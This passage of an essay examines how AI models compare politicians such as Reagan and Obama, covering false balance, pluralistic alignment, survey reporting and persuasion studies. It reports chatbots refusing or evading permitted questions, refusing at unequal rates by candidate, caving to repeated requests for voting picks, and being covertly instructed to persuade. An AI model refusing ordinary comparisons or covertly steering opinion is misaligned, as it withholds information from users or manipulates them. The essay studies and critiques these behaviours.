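A model that is too cautious about taking sides can misinform people. Gemini did this in February 2024 when it wouldn't say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm. Harm was the stated criterion, and the facts settle the question. Hitler had six million Jews murdered and started a war that killed tens of millions of people.

Google soon changed the answer, but milder cases of false balance have appeared since. In July 2025, for example, Meta AI answered a question about Lincoln with one word, "Controversial". Tests from 2026 mostly show models leaning to one side instead. GPT-5.5 usually gave only the left-leaning arguments on political questions, and Claude Opus 5 rarely scored a president's actions as neutral. Neither test included a comparison as extreme as Hitler and Musk, but they suggest that this fault is now more common than refusing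 to reach a conclusion.

False balance also makes a model's other answers less useful. If a model says "it depends on your values" about Hitler, a user learns nothing when it says the same about Reagan and Obama. A model can avoid this by checking whether it can name values that would lead a reasonable person to each answer. If it can't, it should give a verdict. It can name such values for Reagan and Obama, since people who care most about dealing with Congress and foreign governments have reason to prefer Reagan, and people who care most about equal justice have reason to prefer Obama. It would struggle to name values that favor Buchanan over Lincoln, and it would find none that make Musk's memes worse than Hitler.

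A model can avoid false balance and still be polite to people who hold unusual views. Stray suggests that a model needn't hedge about the shape of the earth with most users, but should include the best flat-earth arguments when talking to someone who believes them. The model can still say that the earth is round. It could also explain to an admirer of Buchanan that Buchanan faced a divided party and had only a small army, and still conclude that Lincoln was the better president.

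### Biden and Trump

Biden and Trump are difficult to compare because there is real evidence for a verdict, from both parties. In the 2024 survey, Biden averaged 63 points and Trump 11. Rottinghaus and Vaughn also broke the ratings down by party and ideology, and Biden led in all six groups. His lead was 16 points among Republicans, 19 among conservatives, 48 among moderates and 58 among liberals. Biden himself used the surveys as a kind of verdict. Independence Institute's *The Biden Presidency* (2024) notes that he cited them in his last debate with Trump.

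But those experts were comparing unfinished records. They answered at the end of 2023, before Biden's late withdrawal from the 2024 election, which many Democrats blame for their party's defeat, and before Trump's second term. Experts may also change their minds about the same events. Richard Norton Smith, the C-SPAN adviser, sees a "boomerang effect" in which historians go overboard when a president leaves office and then become less partisan about him. Obama gained 16 points between the Greatness Project's first survey and its latest. If Trump gained as much, Biden would still lead by 36 points overall, but the gap among Republican experts would almost close.

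Values also influenced the ratings. Rottinghaus told the University of Houston that scholars often emphasize "stability of norms", and that Biden benefited from following a tumultuous administration. Stability of norms is a respectable standard, and Trump seriously failed it by trying to overturn the 2020 election. But people who care most about immigration or the cost of living may give it less weight without being mistaken about history. The Independence Institute's essay objects that the academics are overwhelmingly left of center and that many surveys use criteria with little connection to the president's constitutional duties. The academics' political lean doesn't explain why the conservatives among them also preferred Biden, though there were only 20 of them. The objection to the criteria is a disagreement about values, which no survey of academics could settle.

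PragerU's panel put Biden last of 42 in 2025, but PragerU left Trump out, so its respondents never compared the two men, though they probably would have preferred Trump. On the other side, The New Republic named Trump the worst president in 2026, and its experts put Biden on neither their best nor their worst list. One of them, the columnist Jonathan Alter, called Trump more "dangerous to the Constitution" than the rest of the worst list combined, and PragerU's respondents also had the Constitution in mind.

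The public is also divided. Mesa reports on a Politico poll from November 2026 that asked 2,000 adults to rank the four presidents since 2001. In the poll, 52% ranked Trump last and 34% ranked Biden last. Everyone who ranked Trump last ranked Biden above him, so at least 52% thought Biden was the better of the two. With a margin of error of 2 points, that is barely a majority. Among Trump's 2024 voters, 70% of those who call themselves MAGA and 61% of the others ranked Biden last.

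Neither ground supports an overall verdict on Trump and Biden. "Better president" names no criterion, and people can name reasonable values that favor either of them. The scores don't show dominance either. C-SPAN hasn't rated Biden yet, and Siena's 2022 survey, which rated both, ranked Trump higher for luck. Luck is a poor reason to prefer him, but the ranking means that even academics who thought poorly of Trump didn't rate him below Biden on everything. A model should report the academic agreement, including the Republicans' ratings, give the date of the survey, and explain what has happened since.

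For the same reason, a model shouldn't call Biden or Trump the worst president ever. The panels that put them last leaned heavily toward the other party, and panels with a different makeup rank them differently. Republican academics rated both men above Buchanan in 2024, Biden by 33 points and Trump by 17. C-SPAN's historians scored Trump above Buchanan on eight of ten qualities, and below him only on moral authority and administrative skills.

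Narrower questions about Biden and Trump can still have plain answers. Inflation was lower in Trump's first term than in Biden's, while the number of jobs fell over Trump's first term and rose over Biden's. The pandemic strongly affected both measures, so they don't show who managed the economy better. Biden did more than Trump to respect the result of an election his party had lost. He handed over power and attended his successor's inauguration, while Trump tried to reverse his defeat and stayed away. A model should answer each of these questions directly, whichever man the answer favors, although there can be other reasons to hold back when an election is close.

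## How should a model report what experts and the public think?

When neither the facts nor dominance settles a comparison, as with Reagan and Obama, a model can still tell the user how experts and the public judge the two men. But surveys of each group give conflicting results, and a model can mislead people even when all its figures are correct.

### Covering the range or matching the shares

Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for the goal of building AI that reflects disagreement among people. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three versions of it:

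- **Overton pluralism:** a single answer covers every reasonable view. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a viewpoint that someone specifies, as when a user asks how a libertarian would compare Reagan and Obama.
- **Distributional pluralism:** over many answers, the model gives each view as often as a particular population does.

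Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. For Reagan and Obama, the reasonable answers would include "Reagan", "Obama", "about equal" and "neither was any good". Because a false belief can qualify if enough people hold it, the definition suits questions about merit better than factual questions, such as what the unemployment rate was.

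Listing every reasonable view can create false balance, as Sorensen and colleagues warn. One remedy they suggest is to state how much support each view has.

When a user asks which president was best, it is more useful for a model to report the share of people who chose each president than to pick one. Under distributional pluralism, the model would pick one each time, and its picks across many users would match the spread of public opinion. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, 36% of Americans said Obama had done the best job of any president in the past 40 years. A model that matched those responses would name Obama to about 36 users in 100 and give the rest other names, without telling any of them how opinion divides.

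In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that eight models from early 2025 covered, on average, 39% of the views people held on subjects like gun control, religion and family. They asked 1,208 Americans three questions each, from a set of 60. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented them. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views, and counted a view as covered if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4.

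A rare view counts as much as a popular one in that figure. The researchers found six views on gun control. An answer that covered only the most popular one (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would cover a third of the views but two-thirds of the people. When they weighted views by popularity, the models' average score rose to 0.48 out of 1. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only one model, DeepSeek V3, scored higher. The test is strict, since people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it, and newer models may do better.

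An answer can also look neutral without covering many views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier study of perceived slant and found that models covering more views tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). The comparison included only seven models, so the correlation could be due to chance, but it is plausible. For example, "Both presidents had strengths and weaknesses" will offend nobody, and few people would recognize their own opinion in it. Users' preference for neutral answers is therefore not enough to show that those answers report opinion well.

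A model's answer can also become narrower when the user reveals a belief. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* describes a test that split people's free-form comments into separate claims and checked how many a model's answer covered. Models covered fewer claims once the user had revealed a belief. A model should give someone who mentions admiring Reagan the same survey results as anyone else.

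Few researchers have tried to make a model's answers match the distribution of human opinion, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026). One method, Modular Pluralism, combines models that each represent a community, such as Democrats or Republicans, and weights each model by its community's share of the population. It works only if each model represents its community well, which is hard to check. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) presents a newer method that uses invented personas to estimate how opinion divides. On two sets of survey questions, its estimates were 8% to 26% closer to the real distributions than those of Modular Pluralism. They could still be far off, so a model should quote a real poll when one exists.

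### Whose opinions count

Matching a population's opinions requires choosing the population. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population would be right for a general product like ChatGPT. The answer isn't obvious, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world.

Whether Reagan or Obama comes out ahead depends on which group is surveyed and how its answers are weighted. Obama leads among the scholars who answered the 2024 Greatness Project survey, Reagan leads among C-SPAN's respondents, and they tie if Democratic and Republican scholars count equally. If a model reports only what "people" or "experts" think, the user can't tell which group it means.

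A model can also estimate overall opinion accurately while making large errors about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of people in one group and 20% in the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly estimates that 50% of people overall prefer A. Similarly, a chatbot could correctly report that Obama's net rating among Americans is slightly positive and still misjudge his rating among Republicans, which was −60 in YouGov's February 2026 poll.

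Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on the subject and concluded that anyone who claims pluralism must state whose preferences define success. That is a good rule for a chatbot's answers as well. If the chatbot says whose views it is reporting, users can ask about a different group, although the choice of group still isn't neutral.

### What an accurate report contains

A model can make most reports accurate by adding a few details to a vague sentence.

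| Detail | Too vague | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered, how many and when | "Historians say" | "154 scholars of the presidency said in late 2023" |
| Criterion | "Obama did better" | "Obama scored higher for overall greatness" |
| Size of the gap | "Biden ranks above Reagan" | "Biden scored about 1 point out of 100 more than Reagan" |
| Split by party | "Experts prefer Obama" | "Democratic scholars preferred Obama and Republican ones preferred Reagan" |
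| Experts or public | "People consider Kennedy one of the best" | "The public rates Kennedy much more highly than scholars do" |

Rottinghaus and Vaughn invited 525 people to take part in the Greatness Project survey, and only 154 sent usable replies. *Here's where scholars rank all 46 US presidents* (2024), a news story about the project, wrongly gives the number of responses as 525. Its headline is also wrong, because the survey covered 45 presidents. Grover Cleveland counts twice in the usual numbering because he served two separate terms. A chatbot that searches the web could repeat both mistakes, so it should check the organizers' own report.

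For polls of the public, the criterion includes the exact words of the question. In February 2026, 66% of Americans told YouGov that Kennedy was outstanding or above average. In a later poll, only 37% called him a great president, according to YouGov's *Do Americans agree with Trump that he's the greatest U.S. president*. Many people seem to think he was good but not great, which probably explains the gap better than a collapse in his reputation between the polls.

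The share of people who rank a president first can also mislead. Mesa reports a Politico poll on the four presidents since 2001 in which Trump had the second-highest share of first places (28%), behind Obama (51%). But a majority ranked Trump last, while only 8% ranked Obama last. Only 20% ranked Trump second or third, so it would be a poor summary to call him Americans' second choice. A model should also give the share of people who rank a president last, at least for presidents who divide opinion as much as Trump does.

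### Reagan or Obama

Here is how a model could answer "Was Reagan or Obama the better president?" in about 120 words:

> Scholars and the public are both divided. In the latest Presidential Greatness Project survey, from late 2023, 154 scholars gave Obama an average of 74 out of 100 and Reagan 62. Most of the scholars were Democrats, who preferred Obama by 19 points, while the few Republicans preferred Reagan by the same margin. C-SPAN's 2021 survey of 142 historians and other observers put Reagan slightly ahead. His largest lead was on relations with Congress, and Obama's was on equal justice. In Pew Research Center surveys from late 2025 and early 2026, 36% of Americans said Obama had done the best job of any president in the past 40 years, and 21% said Reagan. YouGov's ratings from February 2026 slightly favor Reagan. If one issue matters most to you, I can compare their records on it.

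The answer starts with the division because many users will remember only the first sentence. "Obama ranks 7th and Reagan 16th" would be accurate, but opening with it would amount to a verdict. The answer also gives scores instead of ranks, so users can see that Obama's lead is moderate in one survey and Reagan's is small in the other.

The answer includes the party split because the first survey alone would seem to settle the matter. It uses the word "few" so that users don't put much weight on the Republican average. C-SPAN's survey is older, but leaving it out would hide a disagreement between two scholarly panels. For each president, the answer picks whichever of that survey's ten qualities gave him his largest lead. A rule like this gives a model less room to choose qualities that flatter one man.

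A model should report public opinion in a separate paragraph and cite two polls, because one alone would give the wrong impression. Obama leads when people must pick a single best president, and Reagan leads when they rate each president separately.

The answer omits PragerU's panel of prominent conservatives, though this is a close decision. Users already learn from the preference of Republican scholars that experts on the right favor Reagan, and explaining such an unusual panel would take another sentence. A longer answer should include the panel.

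The answer's main weakness is that it shows how people are divided but gives few of their reasons, so it is incomplete by the standard of Overton pluralism. Its last sentence partly makes up for this by offering to compare the two men's records, and it also lets users choose the criterion.

If the user wants something shorter, about 40 words are enough:

Scholars rated Obama above Reagan in a 2023 survey, but most of those surveyed were Democrats, and the Republican scholars preferred Reagan. C-SPAN's 2021 survey put Reagan slightly ahead. Polls of the public are also mixed. More Americans call Obama the best recent president, but Reagan's overall ratings are slightly higher.

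This version leaves out the scores, the qualities and the offer to say more. It keeps the party split and both pairs of surveys, because omitting any one of them would make the answer favor one president. It also keeps the dates of the expert surveys, since they add only two words.

### How a report can mislead

The most common mistake is probably to present one survey, or even one person, as "experts". *Experts say Trump is "easily the worst president in U.S. history"*, from August 2026, quotes a single political scientist in its headline, Michael Bailey of Georgetown University. The story also cites the 2024 Greatness Project survey, which did rank Trump last, but the word "easily" is Bailey's. Neither the Republican scholars in that survey nor C-SPAN's panel ranked Trump last. A model could say that scholars in the 2024 survey rated Trump lowest. It should save "historians agree" for results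 that hold across panels, like Lincoln's place near the top.

Old surveys are a particular problem with recent presidents. In the first Greatness Project survey, in 2014, Reagan came 11th and Obama 18th. In 2018 Obama came 8th and Reagan 9th, and by 2024 Obama was nine places ahead. A chatbot could cite the same project for a clear Reagan lead, a near tie or a clear Obama lead, depending on which year's news coverage it drew on.

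Obama was still in office for the first of those surveys, but neither man's record changed between the second and the third. Historians' opinions of Reagan had changed once before. Smithsonian magazine's *Who Was the Worst President Ever* (2021) notes that Reagan and Eisenhower were unpopular with historians when they left office and ranked highly by 2021. A model should therefore give a survey's date even when the president left office long ago. If the president is still in office or left recently, it should also mention major events since the survey.

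Another mistake is to treat a partisan panel and a scholarly one as equivalent. "Experts are split, with some ranking Obama 7th and others 38th" gets the numbers right but suggests that the same kind of expert produced both, when the second comes from PragerU's mix of scholars, lawyers, politicians and media figures. Hiding PragerU's survey from a user who asks what conservatives think would be just as bad.

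Models should describe each panel the same way, giving the organizer, the kind of people who took part, and their politics if known. PragerU presents its survey as a response to rankings from a "narrow, left-leaning perspective". A model can report that aim, but it should also mention that Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about six to one in the 2024 scholarly survey. Calling one panel "conservative" and the other simply "historians" would make the scholars seem politically balanced. Likewise, a model should describe The New Republic's panel as experts polled by a liberal magazine.

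Even academic Republicans rate the presidents more like academic Democrats than like PragerU's respondents, so these descriptions don't make the two kinds of panel interchangeable. A model should give the scholars' results first to users who want a scholarly judgment.

A model can also imply a verdict by choosing which facts to report. Trump came 41st of 44 in C-SPAN's 2021 survey. C-SPAN's list of press coverage includes two CNN headlines from the day of the release, one saying that historians didn't consider Trump the worst president and another calling him one of the worst. Both were true, but a model that repeated only the first would leave users with a very different impression than a model that repeated only the second. A model should instead give his rank and the number of presidents ranked.

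### A complaint about incumbents

Selection matters even more when people compare candidates, because voters often know little about them. Labandibar (2026), in *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers*, argues that ChatGPT's "neutral side-by-side comparison" favors incumbents. In her example from September 2026, ChatGPT offered to compare the backgrounds, policy positions and voting records of the candidates for Ohio's 7th congressional district. It then listed the incumbent's committee posts and legislative achievements, and pointed out that the challenger had no such record. Labandibar writes that ChatGPT could leave out a House Ethics Committee investigation into allegations that the incumbent had abused members of his family.

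This account comes from one campaigner, Labandibar, who volunteers for a project that helps Democratic candidates improve how chatbots present them. She doesn't say how often ChatGPT left out the investigation. She also objects that ChatGPT wouldn't hold Republicans responsible for high gas prices, but that is a complaint about ChatGPT not giving a verdict more than about slant. Nothing in her article supports its claim that ChatGPT is "programmed to favor incumbents". A simpler explanation is that journalists and official websites publish far more about people in office. If that is the cause, Republican challengers would be at a disadvantage too, but Labandibar looked only at races with Democratic challengers.

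Still, she has identified a problem with the criteria. A challenger who has never held office has no voting record, so a comparison of voting records is one-sided whatever the model finds. An incumbent's record is relevant, and a model shouldn't leave it out to make things even. But it should also use criteria that apply to both candidates, such as their positions on the main issues, their work before politics and who funds them. It should explain that the challenger has no voting record because she has never held office, without implying that this is a failing.

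The Ohio investigation is harder to handle because voters would want to know about it, but the allegation has not been proven. When reliable outlets have reported a formal investigation of any candidate, a model should mention it, say who is conducting it and that it has not reached a conclusion, and include the candidate's response. Under OpenAI's election policy, which Labandibar quotes, the model should avoid concealing "relevant facts or viewpoints" to nudge a user, so a model that regularly left such investigations out of its comparisons would fall short of that policy.

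### Figures without surveys

Nobody has surveyed experts about most politicians. Sorensen and colleagues point out that for many open-ended questions, data on how often people give each answer may not exist. When there is no data on what experts or the public think, a model should tell the user that.

When no survey covers a politician, a model may use phrases like "widely regarded as effective". These sound like reports of what many people think, but the source may be a single profile or the politician's own website. A model could also estimate what experts would say, with methods like those in *Demographic Pluralism*. But researchers can check such estimates only against real surveys, so they couldn't tell how wrong an estimate was for a state legislator no survey has asked about. A model that presented the estimate as expert opinion would be claiming a consensus that no one has measured.

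The model can still be useful by setting out criteria and evidence. Suppose a user asks which of two state senators has been better. A good answer might begin like this:

> I couldn't find any survey that compares these two. Senator A sponsored twelve bills that became law, mostly small changes to farm rules. Senator B sponsored four, including one that set a new formula for funding schools. Senator A belongs to the majority party, which makes it easier to pass bills. Which issues matter most to you?

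The answer gives the number of laws and what they did, because the number alone would favor A. It also includes which party held the majority, since B may have had fewer chances to pass laws. If some of the evidence comes from a campaign website, the model should say so, because otherwise a candidate's record could seem better just because their website is better.

Pollsters measure approval of governors, some senators and many national leaders, but these ratings are hard to compare because each comes from a different group of voters, who are judging their own politician rather than choosing between two. In a country where it is dangerous to criticize the leader, a rating may be high partly because people are afraid to say they disapprove.

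Expert rankings from different countries don't show which leader was better, because different people compared each leader with different rivals. For example, British academics put Clement Attlee first among twentieth-century prime ministers in 2004, and the 2024 panel of American scholars put Franklin Roosevelt second among presidents. A model can report both results as evidence that scholars in each country think highly of their own leader. It should then say that the rankings don't show which of the two was better, and compare what each did about something both faced, such as the war or the creation of social insurance. Even then, Roosevelt worked with a separately elected Congress, while Attlee led a party with a large majority in Parliament, so the same law could be a greater achievement for one than for the other.

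## When should a model decline to compare?

A model asked whether Reagan or Obama was the better president can decline in three ways. It can refuse the topic, which leaves the user with no information about either man. It can withhold only its own opinion and still describe what each did and how scholars and voters judge them. Or it can reject the format but still respond, for example by writing two sentences when the user demanded one word.

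*What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, by the marketing analytics firm Evertune, reports that none of the six chatbots and AI search products tested in 2026 would say whom to vote for. ChatGPT offered "a neutral comparison" instead. Most of the good reasons for declining support withholding a recommendation, as ChatGPT did, but not refusing to discuss the topic.

### Influence at scale

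The most serious worry about verdicts is that they could sway users' political opinions. A chatbot gives millions of people similar answers, so even a small effect on each could matter in a close election. In several experiments measuring how much AI changes people's political opinions, the results depended heavily on whether the researchers told the model to persuade.

Hause Lin and colleagues published the best-known experiment on candidates in Nature in December 2025. Before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Harris or Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the gain remained a month later. It estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage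 point. People who had opposed the model's candidate moved most. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. But the participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

Opinions on policy moved further in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. The most advanced models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points, and in a follow-up with one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. Models were most persuasive when they gave many facts and pieces of evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made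 them less accurate.

Results for models without such instructions are mixed. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had registered voters discuss Biden's and Trump's policies with one of three models over five exchanges. The models favored Biden, and support for him rose by about 2 points compared with a control group who wrote down their own thoughts instead. Stray notes that the researchers had told the models to include their "own subjective thoughts", so these weren't quite ordinary conversations. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had voters discuss a policy issue with a model. Models told to argue one side moved people by more than 10 points, but the same models had no detectable effect when they talked naturally.

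Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the newest and most realistic test, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built chatbot in daily life. For eight weeks, some of them had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations. The hidden arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

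### From candidates to past presidents

None of these experiments asked about a past president who was no longer running for office, so applying them to Reagan and Obama takes some guesswork. Even a single short answer can change opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but the message alone still moved opinions by about 7 points, judging from their figures. However, a model had written that message to persuade. An answer that sets out both presidents' records is closer to the natural conversations in which Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect.

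The effect probably also depends on how firm people's opinions are. Models moved opinions of Harris and Trump much less than opinions of policies. When Lin's team tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits. Most Americans have made up their minds about Reagan and Obama. A third are unsure about Wilson, so a verdict on him could have more effect, but it's hard to see how that would decide an election.

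Few people ask chatbots outright for voting advice. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. Even that share is a lot of people if a chatbot has enough users, and Velez and colleagues accept that small effects could matter in a close race. The risk of influencing many voters is therefore a good reason for a model not to recommend a candidate, but a weak reason to decline to compare Carter and Reagan.

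A model should not try to avoid influencing users altogether. Stray points out that a model trained never to change anyone's vote would have to argue with users who were changing their minds, or hide good evidence from them. Balanced answers also influence people. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 83 participants in which 31% changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot and 59% after talking to one that always disagreed with them. Influence is mainly a problem when it comes from something other than good evidence, such as an omission or the chatbot's air of authority.

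### Professional reticence

Many people who serve the public keep their politics to themselves at work. The Hatch Act bars most US federal employees from partisan political activity on duty. English law requires state schools to present opposing political views to pupils in a balanced way, and many newspapers forbid their reporters to endorse candidates.

These professions have different reasons for withholding political opinions, and some apply better to a chatbot than others. Civil servants help citizens of every party, who shouldn't have to wonder whether a clerk's opinions will affect their application. This applies well to a chatbot, because someone who asks about Reagan today may want help with a tax form tomorrow. Some Trump supporters in Potter's experiment thought less of AI after hearing pro-Biden answers. Teachers have authority over pupils who can't leave the room, a reason that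 applies to a chatbot used in a classroom but not to one answering an adult who chose to ask. Reporters need the trust of readers on all sides, and Stray adds that appealing to everyone was also good business for newspapers, a motive AI companies share.

Professionals who withhold their political opinions can still discuss political figures. A history teacher who refused to discuss Reagan would be failing at the job. The Hatch Act covers activity aimed at the success or failure of a party or candidate, so a federal archivist is free to tell a visitor that Lincoln was a better president than Buchanan. The example of these professions is a reason for a model to withhold its opinion on Reagan and Obama, but not to refuse to compare their records.

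Declining to take sides can also hide a slant. A reporter who never endorses anyone still decides which facts come first, and some journalists think readers would be better off knowing the reporter's politics. Disclosure is harder for a model because, as Aldahoul and colleagues stress, its positions depend on the role, instructions and wording in the prompt, so it has no single ideology to disclose. But most models' answers to policy questions stayed fairly similar when the researchers reworded the prompt, so a developer could at least publish the lean it measured.

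Stray offers mediators as another example to follow. One mediator he quotes tries to "favor everyone equally", which for Reagan and Obama would mean making each man's case as well as his admirers could.

### Live elections and serving leaders

A model should withhold an overall verdict on a serving leader, because the leader's most important decision may still be to come. The model may also miss the latest part of the leader's record unless it searches the web, as Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* notes about Claude. It can still say whether inflation has fallen so far in a president's term, as long as it dates the figures.

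An answer about candidates may also serve as voting advice. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that about one in eight British voters turned to chatbots for political information around the 2024 general election. Before the local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had used one to decide how to vote (Tech Policy Press, *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters. Let's regulate accordingly*). The chatbots in Evertune's test were cautious. But the day before the US midterms, McQue reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong (2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

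Chatbots have also been bad at matching voters to parties. *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, by Eva Simon, describes a test that the campaign group Liberties ran during Hungary's 2026 election. Researchers wrote five sets of political views, each matching one party's positions, and gave every set to ChatGPT and Gemini ten times for each of two question types. The chatbots usually identified Fidesz, the governing party, from its views, but they often matched Tisza's views to other parties. Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority. Identical prompts sometimes got very different answers.

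Tests in other countries found similar problems. University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that in the Dutch data protection authority's test, several parties almost never appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish experiment in which chatbots recommended some parties far more often than others.

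These failures are a strong reason to withhold recommendations now, but better models may avoid them. Some people would then see no harm in telling voters which party is closest to their views, since that is nearly a question of fact. Others would still object that a match on policy isn't a reason to vote for someone. The chatbots in Hungary took almost no account of tactical voting or possible coalitions, which many voters care about.

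An approaching election is a poor reason to avoid comparing past presidents. The US holds federal elections every two years, so some campaign is nearly always under way.

### What a refusal costs

When a model refuses to compare two political figures and doesn't explain why, the user learns nothing. The AI Security Institute found that people who used a chatbot to look up political issues learned about as much as people who used a search engine, so a refusal can deprive users of information. It can also mislead them about what historians think. If a model says that it doesn't compare presidents, a student who asked about Lincoln and Buchanan may conclude that historians are evenly divided, when they rank Lincoln far higher.

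Users who get no answer may go elsewhere. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a Californian, Robert Siebelink, who faced 61 candidates for governor and asked Claude which ones shared his values. In the same story, Velez says it is important to consider "what is the alternative", since few voters will spend hours on research. The alternative might be a good newspaper, a partisan website or a less careful chatbot, and nobody seems to have measured which is most common.

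Refusals can be biased, too. Potter and colleagues asked 18 models about the effects of Biden's and Trump's policies. The models refused to describe negative effects 36% of the time for Biden and 17% for Trump. For positive effects, they refused 16% of the time for Biden and 21% for Trump. The overall pattern favored Biden, though each refusal may have looked like caution. Those models are now old, but a developer can check a new one for the same bias by swapping the names in the prompt.

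Some refusals don't protect anyone. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics (2023) found that Microsoft's Bing Chat evaded 40% of their questions about elections and often couldn't answer simple questions about the candidates.

The reasons for and against holding back support different treatment for different comparisons:

| Comparison | Discuss it? | Give an overall verdict? | Accept a one-word format? |
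|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln or Buchanan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reagan or Obama | Yes | No, report views | No, add at least a sentence |
| A serving president or a predecessor | Yes, with dates | No, but answer narrow factual questions | Only for narrow factual questions |
| Two current candidates | Yes, on criteria that apply to both | No | Only for narrow factual questions |

### A demand for one word

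Suppose a user writes, "Reagan or Obama? One word." The risk of influencing the user is a fairly weak reason to refuse, because models in the experiments persuaded people mostly with facts and evidence, and a one-word answer contains neither. A better reason is that one word can't explain the values behind the choice. The model should decline the one-word format but keep the answer short: "It's disputed. Scholars rated Obama higher in 2023, but the Republicans among them preferred Reagan."

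A model has no reason to reject a question's format when the facts settle the answer or when one figure is better by every relevant standard. "Lincoln" is a good answer to "Lincoln or Buchanan?", and "Reagan" is a good answer to "Which of the two ranked higher in C-SPAN's 2021 survey?"

People disagree about whether a model should give its pick when the user knows the matter is contested and just wants an answer. Refusing can seem patronizing to an adult who has asked a clear question. But a one-word answer is easy to share as a screenshot, and the people who see it won't know that the user understood the matter was contested.

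### "But what do you think?"

Another user reads a balanced answer about Reagan and Obama and asks, "But what do you think?" The model declines to choose and explains why, and the user asks twice more. Chatbots often pick a side when users keep asking. Journalists from BBC Wales asked five chatbots whom to vote for in the 2026 Welsh election. Some refused at first, but all eventually made a recommendation, according to CARE (2026), a Christian campaign group.

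Repeating a question adds no evidence, so the model's third answer should have the same substance as its first. Otherwise, persistent users get a verdict that others don't. In the Hungarian test, both chatbots often said that they couldn't tell users how to vote and then ranked the parties anyway. Simon suspects that the opening disclaimer made the rest of the answer seem more trustworthy.

Adding a criterion is different from repeating a question. In the Inquirer's story, Georgia voter Chris Johnson asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian. It resisted until he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, then suggested Brad Raffensperger. Johnson had supplied a criterion and a kind of evidence, so a direct answer was reasonable, though he wasn't sure all of it was correct. Similarly, if a user cares most about equal justice, a model can say directly which president C-SPAN's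 historians rated higher on it.

The model shouldn't claim to have no leanings, because tests show that models do. It could say:

> I'd rather not pick one. My training may bias my answers on politics, and my choice wouldn't tell you anything new about either man. Which issue matters most to you?

Some thoughtful people would want the model to answer eventually. A few of Potter's participants said they would enjoy a chatbot with a point of view, and giving a clearly labeled opinion may be more respectful than evading the question a third time. That argument is fairly strong for comparing Coolidge and Wilson. It is weaker for Reagan and Obama, whom many voters still associate with today's parties, and it fails for two current candidates, because the opinion would be voting advice.

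### A persuasive essay for one side

If a student asks for an essay arguing that Carter was a better president than Reagan, the model should write it. The student chose the side, so the essay isn't the model's verdict, and professional reticence is no reason to decline. Speechwriters and debate coaches often make cases they don't believe. The model should also be willing to write an equally good essay for Reagan.

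Such essays need careful fact-checking. In Lin's experiments in the US, Canada and Poland, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-wing ones, even though they were told to stick to facts. If a model does the same with presidents, a student who wants an essay for Reagan will get a less accurate one. The model could also add a line after the essay naming the strongest objection, such as high inflation if the essay argues for Carter. Some users will find this useful, while others will think it spoils what they asked for.

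An essay supporting a current candidate is harder to judge, because it may reach voters who didn't ask for it. AI can also get people to act, according to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which tested models that urged people to sign petitions. Vargiu and Nai expect that campaign rules will need to limit political outreach by AI. But citizens have always written one-sided letters, and a refusal would mostly hurt people who can't afford a speechwriter. It seems fine for a model to help one person write one essay, but not to produce thousands of versions for different kinds of voters. A label saying the text is one-sided may also help, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a warning before a conversation made people harder to persuade.

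### A debate-practice tool

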